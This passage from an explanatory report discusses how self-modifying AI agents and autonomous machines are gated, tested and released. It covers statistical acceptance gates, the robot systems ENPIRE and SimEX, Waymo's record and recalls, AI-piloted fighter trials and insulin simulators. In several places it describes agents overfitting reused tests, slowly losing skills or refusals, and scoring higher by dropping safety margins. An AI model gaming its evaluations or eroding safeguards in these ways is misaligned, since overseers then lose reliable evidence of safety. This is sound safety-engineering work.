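A candidate can also pass because it was the luckiest of many. Suppose an agent writes 100 candidates overnight, all as good as the parent, which succeeds 60% of the time. Each candidate runs on 200 episodes, so its score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. The top candidate will therefore score about 69%, but its expected score on 200 new episodes is still 60%.

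If all the candidates face the same 200 scenes, they share some of their luck, and the best candidate's false advantage over the parent shrinks. With the 3.4-point variation that Wang and colleagues measured, the best of 100 would still seem about six points better than the parent.

Testing each of the 100 candidates at the 5% level would still let about five pass by chance. A simple correction is to divide 5% by the number of candidates, which lowers the threshold to 0.05%. The hammer edit would pass even this test, though Coelho and Solowjow had tried only four versions and used new scenes for the last one.

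Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrote their own instructions. When the models chose between versions using 16 test items, their final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a stricter gate that works like a bet. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and runs both versions on one case after another. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 whenever the candidate fixes a case and by 0.5 whenever it breaks one. It accepts the candidate if the stake ever reaches 20. A candidate that is no better than its parent has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being accepted, however often the tester checks. Eight fixed cases in a row are enough for acceptance. The hammer results would bring the stake to 1.5⁴¹ × 0.5¹³, or about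 2,000.

In ZayxShawn's experiments where no real improvement was available, the usual rule of keeping any change that raises the score accepted 13 to 21 useless or harmful changes per run, while PACE accepted almost none. However, Hu and Tang found that the stricter rules they tested did not produce better final results than the usual rule. A stricter rule may still be worthwhile in high-stakes settings, because each unnecessary change has to go through all the later safety tests and may introduce a fault that the score does not measure.

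### Using the same test cases again

If an agent sees its test score after every attempt, it can keep whatever changes happen to suit those particular cases, even if it never sees the cases themselves. Using new cases for every decision prevents this but takes a lot of resources.

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) shows that one hidden test set can serve many decisions if the agent learns only whether it passed. For example, a gate might score six kinds of task and make 100 decisions, with every score required to be within five points of the truth at 95% confidence. If the gate uses new cases each time, it needs about 2,160 cases per kind of task for each decision, or 216,000 in all. If it reuses one set and replaces it after five acceptances, it needs about 6,800. These are worst-case figures, and the saving disappears if the agent sees scores or failed cases.

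### Small losses over many rounds

An agent can gradually lose any skill, just as it can lose its refusals, if the gate compares each candidate only with its parent. Hamm and Zhang prove that also comparing every candidate with the starting version limits the total loss. However many changes the gate accepts, performance on any kind of task can fall below its starting level by at most the loss the gate tolerates plus twice the largest error in the scores.

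The researchers tested this with a language model that rewrote its instructions for six kinds of mathematical task. In 13 of 30 runs without a check against the starting version, the score on at least one kind of task fell more than 20 points below its starting level while the average rose. In one run, the average rose from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Later changes repaired all 13 losses, so testing only the final version would have missed them. If the robot had been working among people when its braking was at its worst, a later repair would not have undone any harm it caused. No such loss occurred in the 15 runs with the check. The check also made the gate reject some useful changes, so the average gain was 37 points instead of 44.

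The risk of physical harm adds up too. Let *V*ₖ be a safety violation in round *k*, and let δₖ be an upper bound on its probability. Zhou and colleagues give a limit for *K* rounds together:

Pr(any violation in *K* rounds) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

Suppose the warehouse robot changes every night and has at most a 1% chance of injuring someone the next day. Over a year these bounds add up to 365%, so they don't guarantee any limit on the year's risk. To keep that risk below 5%, the daily risk has to stay below about 1 in 7,300. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 21,900 injury-free trial days, or 60 years, for each night's version, and each result would still hold with only 95% confidence.

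The formula does not require the rounds to be independent, but each δₖ must be valid for the version that actually runs and for everything that led up to it. Worn brakes can invalidate a bound even if the software stays the same. Zhou and colleagues also count the risk from rejected trials, recovery and resetting, because a candidate can injure someone during a test it fails.

A similar sum can limit the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each new edit a smaller share of a fixed error budget, so that the total stays within the budget however many edits follow. *SGM* (2025) adds that a restart must not reset the count, and that no candidate may alter the record of how much of the budget has been used. Such a budget limits only mistaken acceptances, so a change that really improves speed can be accepted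 and still hurt someone.

### Tests that can return "no solution"

Most of these gates test whether the candidate improves on its parent, but a gate can instead require the candidate to meet a fixed standard. High-confidence policy improvement, a method from 2015, limits the probability of accepting a policy whose expected performance is below a chosen level. Seldonian algorithms extend this idea to rules about behaviour, such as a limit on how often a system causes harm.

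*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies a Seldonian test to the training of language models. The algorithm splits its data in two and uses one part to choose a candidate. It uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on how unsafe the candidate could plausibly be. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

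For example, suppose the warehouse robot may pass too close to a picker in at most 5% of simulated encounters, and the operator wants 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, gives this upper bound after *n* independent encounters:

upper bound = observed rate + √(ln(1/0.05) / 2*n*)

If the robot passes too close in 20 of 1,000 encounters, the observed rate is 2% but the upper bound is 5.9%, so the algorithm returns "no solution". With 40 of 2,000, the observed rate is the same but the bound falls to 4.7%, and the candidate passes. The algorithm can therefore reject a safe candidate because there is too little data.

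*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) defends letting an algorithm answer "no solution", because one that always had to return a candidate might have to return an unsafe one. The operator can then go back to the older system, if there is one. The paper also points out that an algorithm that always answered "no solution" would meet the definition, so a good one must find acceptable candidates reasonably often.

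Reverting to the parent version is safe only if that version is safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate an existing one trained by someone else. The guarantee also weakens if an agent keeps submitting new candidates for testing on the same safety data until one passes, which is the best-of-100 problem again. The guarantee covers only the measured harm, under conditions like those in the data.

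### Accepting a version and releasing it

Accepting a version as the new parent does not release it for use. The warehouse agent could accept a new version every night in its sandbox while the robots on the floor keep running the version from three weeks ago. If the gate wrongly accepts a version, it does little harm while it stays in the sandbox, because people can still find the fault before it reaches a robot.

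A decision to release a modified version needs evidence that the robot experiments with gates and weight edits described above do not provide. All of them took place in simulation, and most measured whether the robot finished its task. None tested whether a person could safely stand next to it. Zhou and colleagues want the policy, sensors, monitor and backup controller assessed together, because a new policy may move the robot in ways that the old monitor cannot recognise or the old controller cannot stop.

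The two decisions may also need different comparisons. The nightly gate compares the candidate with last night's version, but the supervisor has to compare it with the version the pickers work beside now. If the agent has accepted 20 changes since that version was installed, the pickers will encounter 20 small, individually acceptable differences on the same morning.

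## Simulation and staged trials for robots, cars and aircraft

After a gate accepts a new version, engineers still have to find out how it behaves on a real machine. Robot arms, automated cars and military aircraft all start in simulation, but they move on to real work at very different speeds. A research arm can go from a simulator to a real table in an afternoon, because a failed trial may break nothing more than a plate. A car shares the road with people who never agreed to take part in a test, and an aircraft can't stop mid-flight if something goes wrong. AI agents changed the software in the two robot systems below. People directed the changes to the cars and the aircraft, but they also had to test versions that differed from the one that had earned a good record.

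### How engineers build and vary a simulator

A robot simulator needs a description of the scene and a physics engine, which is a program that calculates how objects move. The description gives the shape, mass and position of every object, the robot's joints and motors, and the placement of its cameras. The engine advances time in steps, often a few milliseconds long. At each step it adds up the forces on every object, including friction, and calculates new speeds and positions. The robot's control program receives simulated images and joint angles and sends back its next command, as it would on a real robot.

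The results depend on numbers that somebody has to measure. If the warehouse robot lets go of a box moving at speed *v*, the box slides a distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*)

where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between box and floor, and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At one metre per second, the box slides 17 centimetres if *μ* is 0.3 and 8.5 centimetres if *μ* is 0.6. An engineer can measure *μ* for today's cartons, but dust, damp or a new supplier may change it next week.

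Domain randomisation trains the robot for a range of values instead of a single one. Engineers choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as friction, mass, motor delay or lighting, and the simulator draws new values for every practice attempt. If *ξ* stands for the values drawn and *J*(*π*, *ξ*) for how well policy *π* does under them, training looks for the policy with the highest average:

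maximise E[*J*(*π*, *ξ*)] over all policies *π*

The real conditions will hopefully fall within the simulated ranges. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues showed that this can work for vision by training a network only on simulated images with random colours, textures and lighting. The network could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

But an average can hide a dangerous condition. If the simulator draws *μ* evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, and the policy fails whenever *μ* is below 0.22, the policy will pass 95% of the simulated trials but may fail every time on a wet floor. Testers can catch this by reporting success separately for each part of the range. Wider ranges cover more conditions but can produce a slow, overcautious policy, since the same behaviour has to work in all of them. Widening the ranges also doesn't help with anything missing from the simulator, such as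 a picker's arm.

The simplest way to move a policy to hardware is to copy it unchanged. Engineers can also train it further on real attempts, or use real attempts to correct the simulator. The weight edits in the previous section were tested only in simulation, but two other systems from 2026 let coding agents improve real robots. Both used the same model of two-armed tabletop robot, and they differed mainly in how much they relied on physical trials.

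### ENPIRE: experiments on real robots

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents run experiments directly on hardware. In the first of two stages, the agents build what they need to experiment without supervision: limits on how the robot arms may move, a program that checks whether a trial succeeded, and a routine that puts the objects back afterwards. People supply a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and assess what the agents have built. After that, the agents can use these parts but not change them.

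In the second stage, an agent can rewrite the code that trains or controls the robot. It repeats a cycle:

1. It reads the logs and published research, and forms a hypothesis about what would help.
2. It changes the code and, if necessary, trains a new policy.
3. It runs the policy on the robot, and the fixed program scores each trial.
4. The reset routine restores the scene, and the agent studies the results.

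The fleet had eight stations, each with its own robot, computer and agent. The agents shared code through Git, a system for tracking versions of software, and copied or merged one another's successful changes.

Xiao and colleagues tested a robot on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into 4-millimetre holes, seating a graphics card in its socket, and cutting a zip tie. They report success rates of 99% on tasks including the block, the pins and the zip tie, counting a trial as a success if the robot manages the task within eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44% of them would reach 99% within eight attempts. The real attempts were not independent, because the robot could react to its last mistake, and recovering from mistakes is a useful skill. But a high success rate after retries is not reassuring if the first failed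 attempt can break someone's finger.

For the pins, the agents had to succeed 50 times in a row. By the 3/*n* rule, that excludes only failure rates above about 6%, even with the retries.

Xiao and colleagues measure the practice mainly in hours. One robot needed about five hours to master the block task, while eight robots needed about two. The larger fleet therefore used more robot time, about 16 robot-hours instead of five. For the pins, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The robots stood idle for part of the time while the agents read logs and wrote code.

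The block task also shows why real trials might be worth running. Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents on the task. All three solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movement varied between trials.

### SimEX: repairs tested in simulation first

*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) kept physical trials to a minimum. The agent first builds a rough simulator from a photograph of the workspace, a list of the objects in it and a library of 3D shapes. It then develops a toolbox made up of a file of functions for seeing and moving and a file of instructions that records the functions' known limits. For each attempt at a task, a language model writes a short program that calls these functions. The program is thrown away afterwards, so lasting improvements have to go into the toolbox.

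Before any physical trial, the agent invents tasks for itself in the simulator and varies the objects, their mass and friction, and the robot's starting position. It picks one weakness, tries to fix it, and retests some of the tasks it could already do. Four copies of this process run in parallel for 20 rounds of improvement each. In a simulated version of the barcode task described below, success fell from 85% to 69% without retesting the old tasks.

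The agent then adapts the toolbox to the real robot. Each round takes one physical trial:

1. The robot attempts the task once and records what it sees and does.
2. The same program runs in the simulator. If the simulated result differs in a way that matters, the agent corrects the simulator and tries again.
3. The agent writes down several possible explanations for any failure and prepares four candidate repairs.
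4. All four candidates and the current toolbox run on a replay of the trial and on five new simulated scenes.
5. The agent studies the results and chooses the version for the next physical trial.

One physical trial leads to about 30 simulated ones. After five rounds, which took about ten minutes of robot time per task, Hu and colleagues froze the toolbox and ran ten final trials on each of three tasks.

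| Method | Moving four plates to a box | Folding a towel | Scanning and storing two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only, no physical practice | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ENPIRE's method, limited to five physical trials | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| SimEX | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The simulation-only version went through the same first stage as SimEX but succeeded in only 2 of 30 trials, compared with 26 for SimEX. The difference came from a few real trials and the repairs based on them. The comparison with ENPIRE is less fair, because Hu and colleagues rebuilt that method for their own setup and gave it ten minutes per task, while the original ran for hours. It shows that SimEX makes better use of five trials, but doesn't show that it eventually produces better robots. With only 30 final trials, SimEX's true success rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 96%.

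Hu and colleagues replaced the real robot with a second, independently written simulator so they could repeat the comparison many times. On seven barcode tasks, SimEX succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 58% when the agent repaired the toolbox after each trial without testing the repairs in simulation. The rough simulator was useful for choosing between repairs even though it poorly predicted whether the robot would succeed.

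SimEX has no acceptance gate of the kind described in the previous section. The agent sees the simulated scores but may choose a lower-scoring repair if it distrusts the simulator. This is reasonable when the next step is one supervised attempt to fold a towel, but not when the robot will next work a shift alongside warehouse pickers.

### What limited harm in the robot experiments

| | ENPIRE | SimEX |
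|---|---|---|
| Where agents test most changes | On real robots | In simulation |
| Physical practice | Hours, on up to eight robots | Five trials per task, about ten minutes |
| Who resets the scene | A program | A person |
| Main physical protection | Movement limits and grippers with limited force | Few trials, with an operator watching |

In ENPIRE, a trial ends as soon as an arm exceeds its movement limits. The grippers squeeze with a limited force instead of closing to a fixed width, so if a pin misses its hole, the gripper stalls instead of damaging the pin or itself. Xiao and colleagues call this essential because the robots run unattended. The agents have unrestricted internet access and don't need permission for each command, so safety depends on limiting the robot rather than closely controlling the agent.

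SimEX exposes the robot to far fewer untested programs, but a person has to reach into the workspace after each trial to put the towel or the plates back, and the arm could hit that person if it moved at the wrong moment. An automatic reset would remove both the danger and the need for the operator's help, which Hu and colleagues name as future work. A warehouse could sensibly combine the two approaches by screening repairs in simulation and running real trials in a cell that resets itself.

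Much of the safety in both experiments came from the tasks, since a small arm on a fixed base does little damage if it drops a plate. Neither success rate measures how the robot would behave if someone leaned across the table.

### How an automated car reaches the road

Developers of automated cars usually begin by feeding sensor data from an earlier drive into the new software and comparing its decisions with the old version's. This is an offline benchmark, so the recording does not respond to the new software's decisions. If the old version braked for a cyclist and the new one would not, the recorded cyclist still rides on as though the car had braked. In a simulation, the cyclist can swerve or be hit, but only as a model of cyclists predicts.

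Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, says it tests its whole system in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, and also tests the system's parts separately (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020). According to the company's summary of its safety framework (Waymo, 2020), engineers stage particular dangers in simulation and on closed courses, where they can control what happens. They also simulate whole deployments over many miles of varied driving to estimate how often something goes wrong. A staged test might check whether the car brakes for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, and a simulated deployment can show whether it also brakes too often for people who stay on the pavement.

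Waymo's safety report (2020) gives totals of more than 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation, or about 750 simulated miles for every real one. The simulated total is more than 50 times the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to test the death rate, but their figure was for real roads.

Companies first test autonomous cars on public roads with a trained specialist behind the wheel, then without a driver, and then start a service that carries passengers. California has a separate permit for each step. According to a California State Assembly document, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, six have a permit to test without one, and only Waymo has a permit to deploy. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, of which 4.2 million were driverless.

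Waymo repeats this assessment for each new version of its software. Waymo (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that a version must meet before deployment and a governance structure for making the decision. One test compares the software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modeled driver who is sober and looking at the danger. This is a harder standard than average human driving, which includes driving by people who are drunk or looking at a phone.

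### Waymo's injury-crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
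| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance, a reduction of about 82%. The company takes its own crashes from reports that US law requires. For human drivers, it uses police records from the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Because people don't report every crash to the police, it also assumes 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

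The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers in each city depends heavily on the human crash rate. Waymo's injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so the reported reduction is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found the opposite pattern, with crash rates reduced by 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Overall, the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The IIHS figures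 don't appear to be limited to crashes with injuries, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both studies found a large overall reduction, but the figures for single cities are much less certain.

The comparison has other limits. It includes all human drivers, so it can't show whether Waymo is safer than a careful driver. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The human figures leave out freeways. Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Software can prevent the car from running a red light, but it can do less about an inattentive driver behind it.

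Waymo changed its software over the course of the 271 million miles, so they test its process for approving changes rather than any single program. That evidence is valuable, and an operator of self-modified agents could collect the same kind. If a hundred nightly versions passed the same approval process and then hurt nobody, a supervisor would have some reason to trust the process, though less reason to trust it with a kind of change it had never been used on.

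### The freeway suspension and the recalls

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. Three cars had entered restricted zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, for the second time that year.

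Two recalls followed within days, covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for driving in closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault, for which it was still developing a remedy.

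The company had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars for the same fault in June, after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Either the earlier measures didn't work at all such sites, or the tests didn't include enough of them. Road works are hard to test for because crews put out cones differently each night, and a car's map may still show a closed lane as open.

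This fault could not have shown up in Waymo's injury figures. A car that enters a closed lane and misses the workers does not add to the injury crash count, and the figures for human drivers left out freeways anyway. An operator could have an excellent crash record while its cars still pose a serious hazard, so it needs to count near misses separately. Near misses are also more common than injuries, so counting them can reveal a problem sooner.

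Staging did limit the exposure, because Waymo had opened freeways to its cars in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Freeway permission was separate, so the DMV could withdraw it while the cars kept running on city streets. Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with trained specialists aboard (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026), so the software went back one stage only on the roads where it had failed.

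### Learned pilots in a modified F-16

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers originally modified it to imitate how other aircraft handle, so experimental software can fly it while the ordinary F-16 controls remain available. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme to test whether AI pilots could fight at close range and earn the trust of human pilots.

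The AI pilots learned by trial and error in simulation. In August 2020, one beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a simulated contest. AI pilots first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. By September 2023, the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month, an AI-controlled fighter flew dogfights against a human-piloted one for the first time.

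The line count is large but hard to interpret. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour completely without changing a line of code, and thousands of new lines may only record data. DARPA's announcement of the dogfights also doesn't describe the checks each revision passed before take-off, which would be better evidence about safety than the line count.

In the trials, the AI flew defensive manoeuvres first, then head-on attacks in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the AI off, but DARPA says they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft's own system also hands control back to the safety pilot if the experimental program exceeds preset limits.

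These protections mattered more than the flight record. By the 3/*n* rule, even 21 flights of a single version without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one flight in seven, and the software changed between flights. The team could fly software this new because a person and a separate control system could take over.

In a similar trial in Sweden between 28 May and 3 June 2025, an AI pilot called Centaur, made by the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen E fighter three times with a safety pilot aboard. On the third flight it faced a real aircraft instead of a simulated one. Saab, which makes the Gripen E, keeps the flight software separate from the tactical software, so engineers can revise the tactics without changing the code that flies the aircraft. DARPA has started a programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which extends the work to several aircraft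 fighting at longer range.

### What a trial costs and whether the machine can stop

| | Robot arm | Automated car | Fighter aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trial | About two minutes of robot time in SimEX | Little per mile, but the public shares the risk | A crewed flight in a one-of-a-kind aircraft |
| Who or what can intervene | Force and movement limits, or an operator nearby | A specialist in supervised trials, but no driver once the service is driverless | A safety pilot and automatic limits |
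| Time to intervene | Hundredths of a second for automatic limits | Often about a second | About a second at the closest approach |
| Can it simply stop? | Usually | Often, but not safely everywhere | No |

Engineers can test fewer versions when each trial takes more time or money. An agent that changes a robot arm every night could give each version five physical trials in ten minutes. The X-62A flew about once every two weeks on average, so a piloting program that changed every night would go through about 14 versions between flights. Engineers would have to judge most of those versions in simulation alone, and they would need strict criteria for choosing which one to fly.

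People can intervene only if they have time. If 1,200 miles per hour was the two fighters' closing speed, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot can't wait until then to decide whether the AI will turn away, so the trial needs a minimum distance at which the pilot takes over. A car at 65 miles per hour travels 29 metres in a second. Uber's operator in Tempe had about a second after she looked up, which was not enough. A robot arm is easier to make safe, because a limit on the gripper's force works without anyone watching.

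Stopping is the simplest way to end a failed trial, but it helps only if the machine is safe when it stands still. A robot arm can usually freeze, unless it is holding something heavy over a person. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, so its designers often have it pull over instead. Pulling over can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a car driven by a person knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the type of collision and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits. An aircraft cannot stop safely until it has landed, so its backup pilot has to be ready from the first take-off.

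## Simulated patients, silent trials and supervised use in medicine

A drug dose keeps working after someone notices that it was wrong, so doctors can't halt it the way an operator halts a robot arm. Suppose an agent that sets insulin doses on a hospital ward rewrites its dosing code to respond sooner after meals. If the new code gives too much insulin, a patient's blood sugar may fall for hours, and very low blood sugar can cause seizures or death. The hospital can first test the new code on simulated patients and past patients' records. It can then run the code silently alongside the doctors, and finally let it treat people while doctors check its decisions.

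### A computer model of a person with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose). Many wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and a control program can link the two. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the UVA/Padova simulator to test such programs. It combines models of the body, the pump and the sensor, including the sensor's delays and errors (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, 2009).

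The body model tracks where glucose comes from and where it goes. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, give this equation for glucose in the blood:

dGₚ/dt = EGP + Ra − Uᵢᵢ − E − k₁Gₚ + k₂Gₜ

Gₚ is the amount of glucose in the blood and Gₜ the amount in the tissues. EGP is the glucose the body produces, mainly in the liver, and Ra is the glucose arriving from food. Uᵢᵢ is what the brain and red blood cells use, and E is what the kidneys remove. The last two terms describe glucose moving into the tissues and back. Insulin lowers EGP and makes the tissues use glucose faster, both after a delay. The delay makes dosing difficult, because a controller that keeps adding insulin until glucose starts to fall has already given too much.

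A virtual patient is a set of values for the parameters in these equations, such as how strongly the liver responds to insulin. The first version, from 2008, had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its developers had reliable ranges only for adults without diabetes, so they adjusted the averages, for instance by making children more sensitive to insulin and adolescents less so. The 2013 version rejects virtual patients with implausible combinations of values, though this may also exclude some unusual combinations that occur in real people.

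*Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating one patient's day takes less than two seconds, so one computer can simulate a day for all 300 patients in ten minutes. Engineers can also simulate failures that would be unethical to test on people. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a faulty pump emptying its full 300-unit reservoir at top speed into patients whose glucose was steady at 110 milligrams per decilitre. A very insulin-sensitive patient's glucose fell to 70, the bottom of the usual target range, in 37.5 minutes. A patient with low sensitivity took more than two hours to reach that level. An alarm that gave nurses an hour to respond would therefore protect the second patient but not the first.

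In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of certain insulin control programs. That April it allowed a human trial to begin based on simulated tests alone. Kovatchev and colleagues warned against labeling the simulator as approved, and described simulation as a step that comes before clinical trials and cannot replace them. Many later papers still call the simulator "FDA-approved".

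### What the virtual patients left out

Low blood sugar, which can be dangerous, occurred much more often in early human trials than in the 2008 simulator, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014). The simulator had left out the stronger effect that insulin has when glucose is already low. The 2013 version added this effect, along with glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

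Dalla Man and colleagues note that the FDA had accepted both versions only for single-meal scenarios. Users could simulate several meals, but the results would be unrealistic because the patients' characteristics stayed the same all day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that a given meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. A 2017 version added daily changes in insulin sensitivity and the rise in glucose that many people have around dawn. The simulator leaves out physical activity, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*.

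These omissions matter more when an agent is modifying itself to score well. An engineer who knows that exercise lowers glucose might leave a safety margin in the evening dose, but an agent that practises only on virtual patients who never exercise has no reason to keep that margin and may score higher without it.

### Insulin controllers that learn

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, tested learned insulin controllers on a version of the simulator with 30 virtual patients. They trained one controller to act as a competent doctor and recorded its treatment decisions, which came at irregular intervals, as they do on a ward. They then used these records to train other controllers with three methods, one that copied the recorded decisions and two that were designed to find better ones.

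Researchers who use hospital records often group events into equal blocks of time before training, because most learning methods are designed for regular time steps. Frost and colleagues trained each controller on the original records, on records grouped into two-hour or four-hour blocks, and on records filled in at ten-minute steps. In tests on virtual patients, the two methods that searched for better decisions did better than the simulated doctor when trained on the original records. Every controller trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the doctor, and some scored up to 60% lower than controllers trained on the original records.

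A self-modified agent's changes to data preparation therefore need the same tests as changes to its dosing rule. An agent could clean its training data, leave its dosing code unchanged, and still produce a worse controller.

Some learned controllers have gone on to human trials. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a small trial in which the same people used a neural network and an established control program at different times. Their glucose was in the target range 86.1% of the time with the neural network and 87.5% with the established program, and too low 1.9% and 1.8% of the time, respectively. The neural network did not control glucose better, but it needed only a sixth of the computation.

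### Simulated hospitals and operating rooms

A diabetes simulator can test a dose but not a conversation or a diagnosis. In *Agent Hospital* (2024), Junkai Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University built a simulated hospital where language models play the patients, nurses and doctors. The doctor agents learn without any change to their weights, by saving cases they handled correctly, writing down lessons from their mistakes, and looking up both when a similar patient arrives. After about 10,000 virtual patients, an agent correctly answered 93.06% of a set of medical exam questions on respiratory diseases.

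Each doctor is therefore a self-modified agent, and the exam questions are a useful outside check because they did not come from the simulation. But they test knowledge, and a good score does not show how the agent would treat a real patient who forgets to mention a symptom. The virtual patients also describe their illnesses as a language model would, so an agent may learn to diagnose from unusually clear descriptions.

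Surgical researchers need a simulated room as well as a simulated patient. In November 2026 Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University presented a humanoid robot that clears away bottles and other objects after an operation. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) describes how the researchers use recordings of a real operating room to make a three-dimensional replica. They can then generate the robot's camera view from any position. The team tried variations of the task in the replica, selected one version of the software, and ran it on a real robot in a mock operating room.

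The replica lets the team move a bottle or dim a light many times without taking a room away from patients. The team can then use the mock room to find what the replica got wrong. Unberath argued that a robot that chooses its own movements needs different evidence from existing surgical machines that carry out a fixed plan. Testers can concentrate on accuracy and repeatability when the plan is fixed, but they also have to cover the range of anatomy, rooms and situations in which a robot will make its own choices. A robot that modifies its software may choose differently anywhere in that range, so testers would have to repeat the tests under all these varied conditions, not only the demonstration.

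### Why past records cannot replay a treatment

Hospitals have millions of real patient records, but these are a limited substitute for a simulator when testing a new dosing policy, because each record shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received. If a dosing agent would have given more insulin at noon than the patient received, the record doesn't show what the patient's glucose would have been at one o'clock.

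Importance weighting tries to get around this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. If doctors gave a drug to one in five similar patients, each patient who received it counts five times in an estimate of what would happen if everyone did. For *n* patients with several decisions each, the estimate is:

estimated result = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / *n*

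Here rᵢ is patient *i*'s outcome, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death. The weight wᵢ is the product of one ratio for each decision in the patient's record. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy would make that decision, divided by the probability that the doctors would.

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients, each with five dosing decisions. At each decision, doctors gave a high dose 20% of the time and a standard dose otherwise. The new policy always gives the high dose. A patient's record matches the policy only if the patient got the high dose all five times. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, so about three patients will match. Each of them has a weight of 3,125, and everyone else has a weight of zero.

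| Patients who match the new policy | Survivors among them | Estimated survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 31% |
| 3 | 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 4 | 125% |

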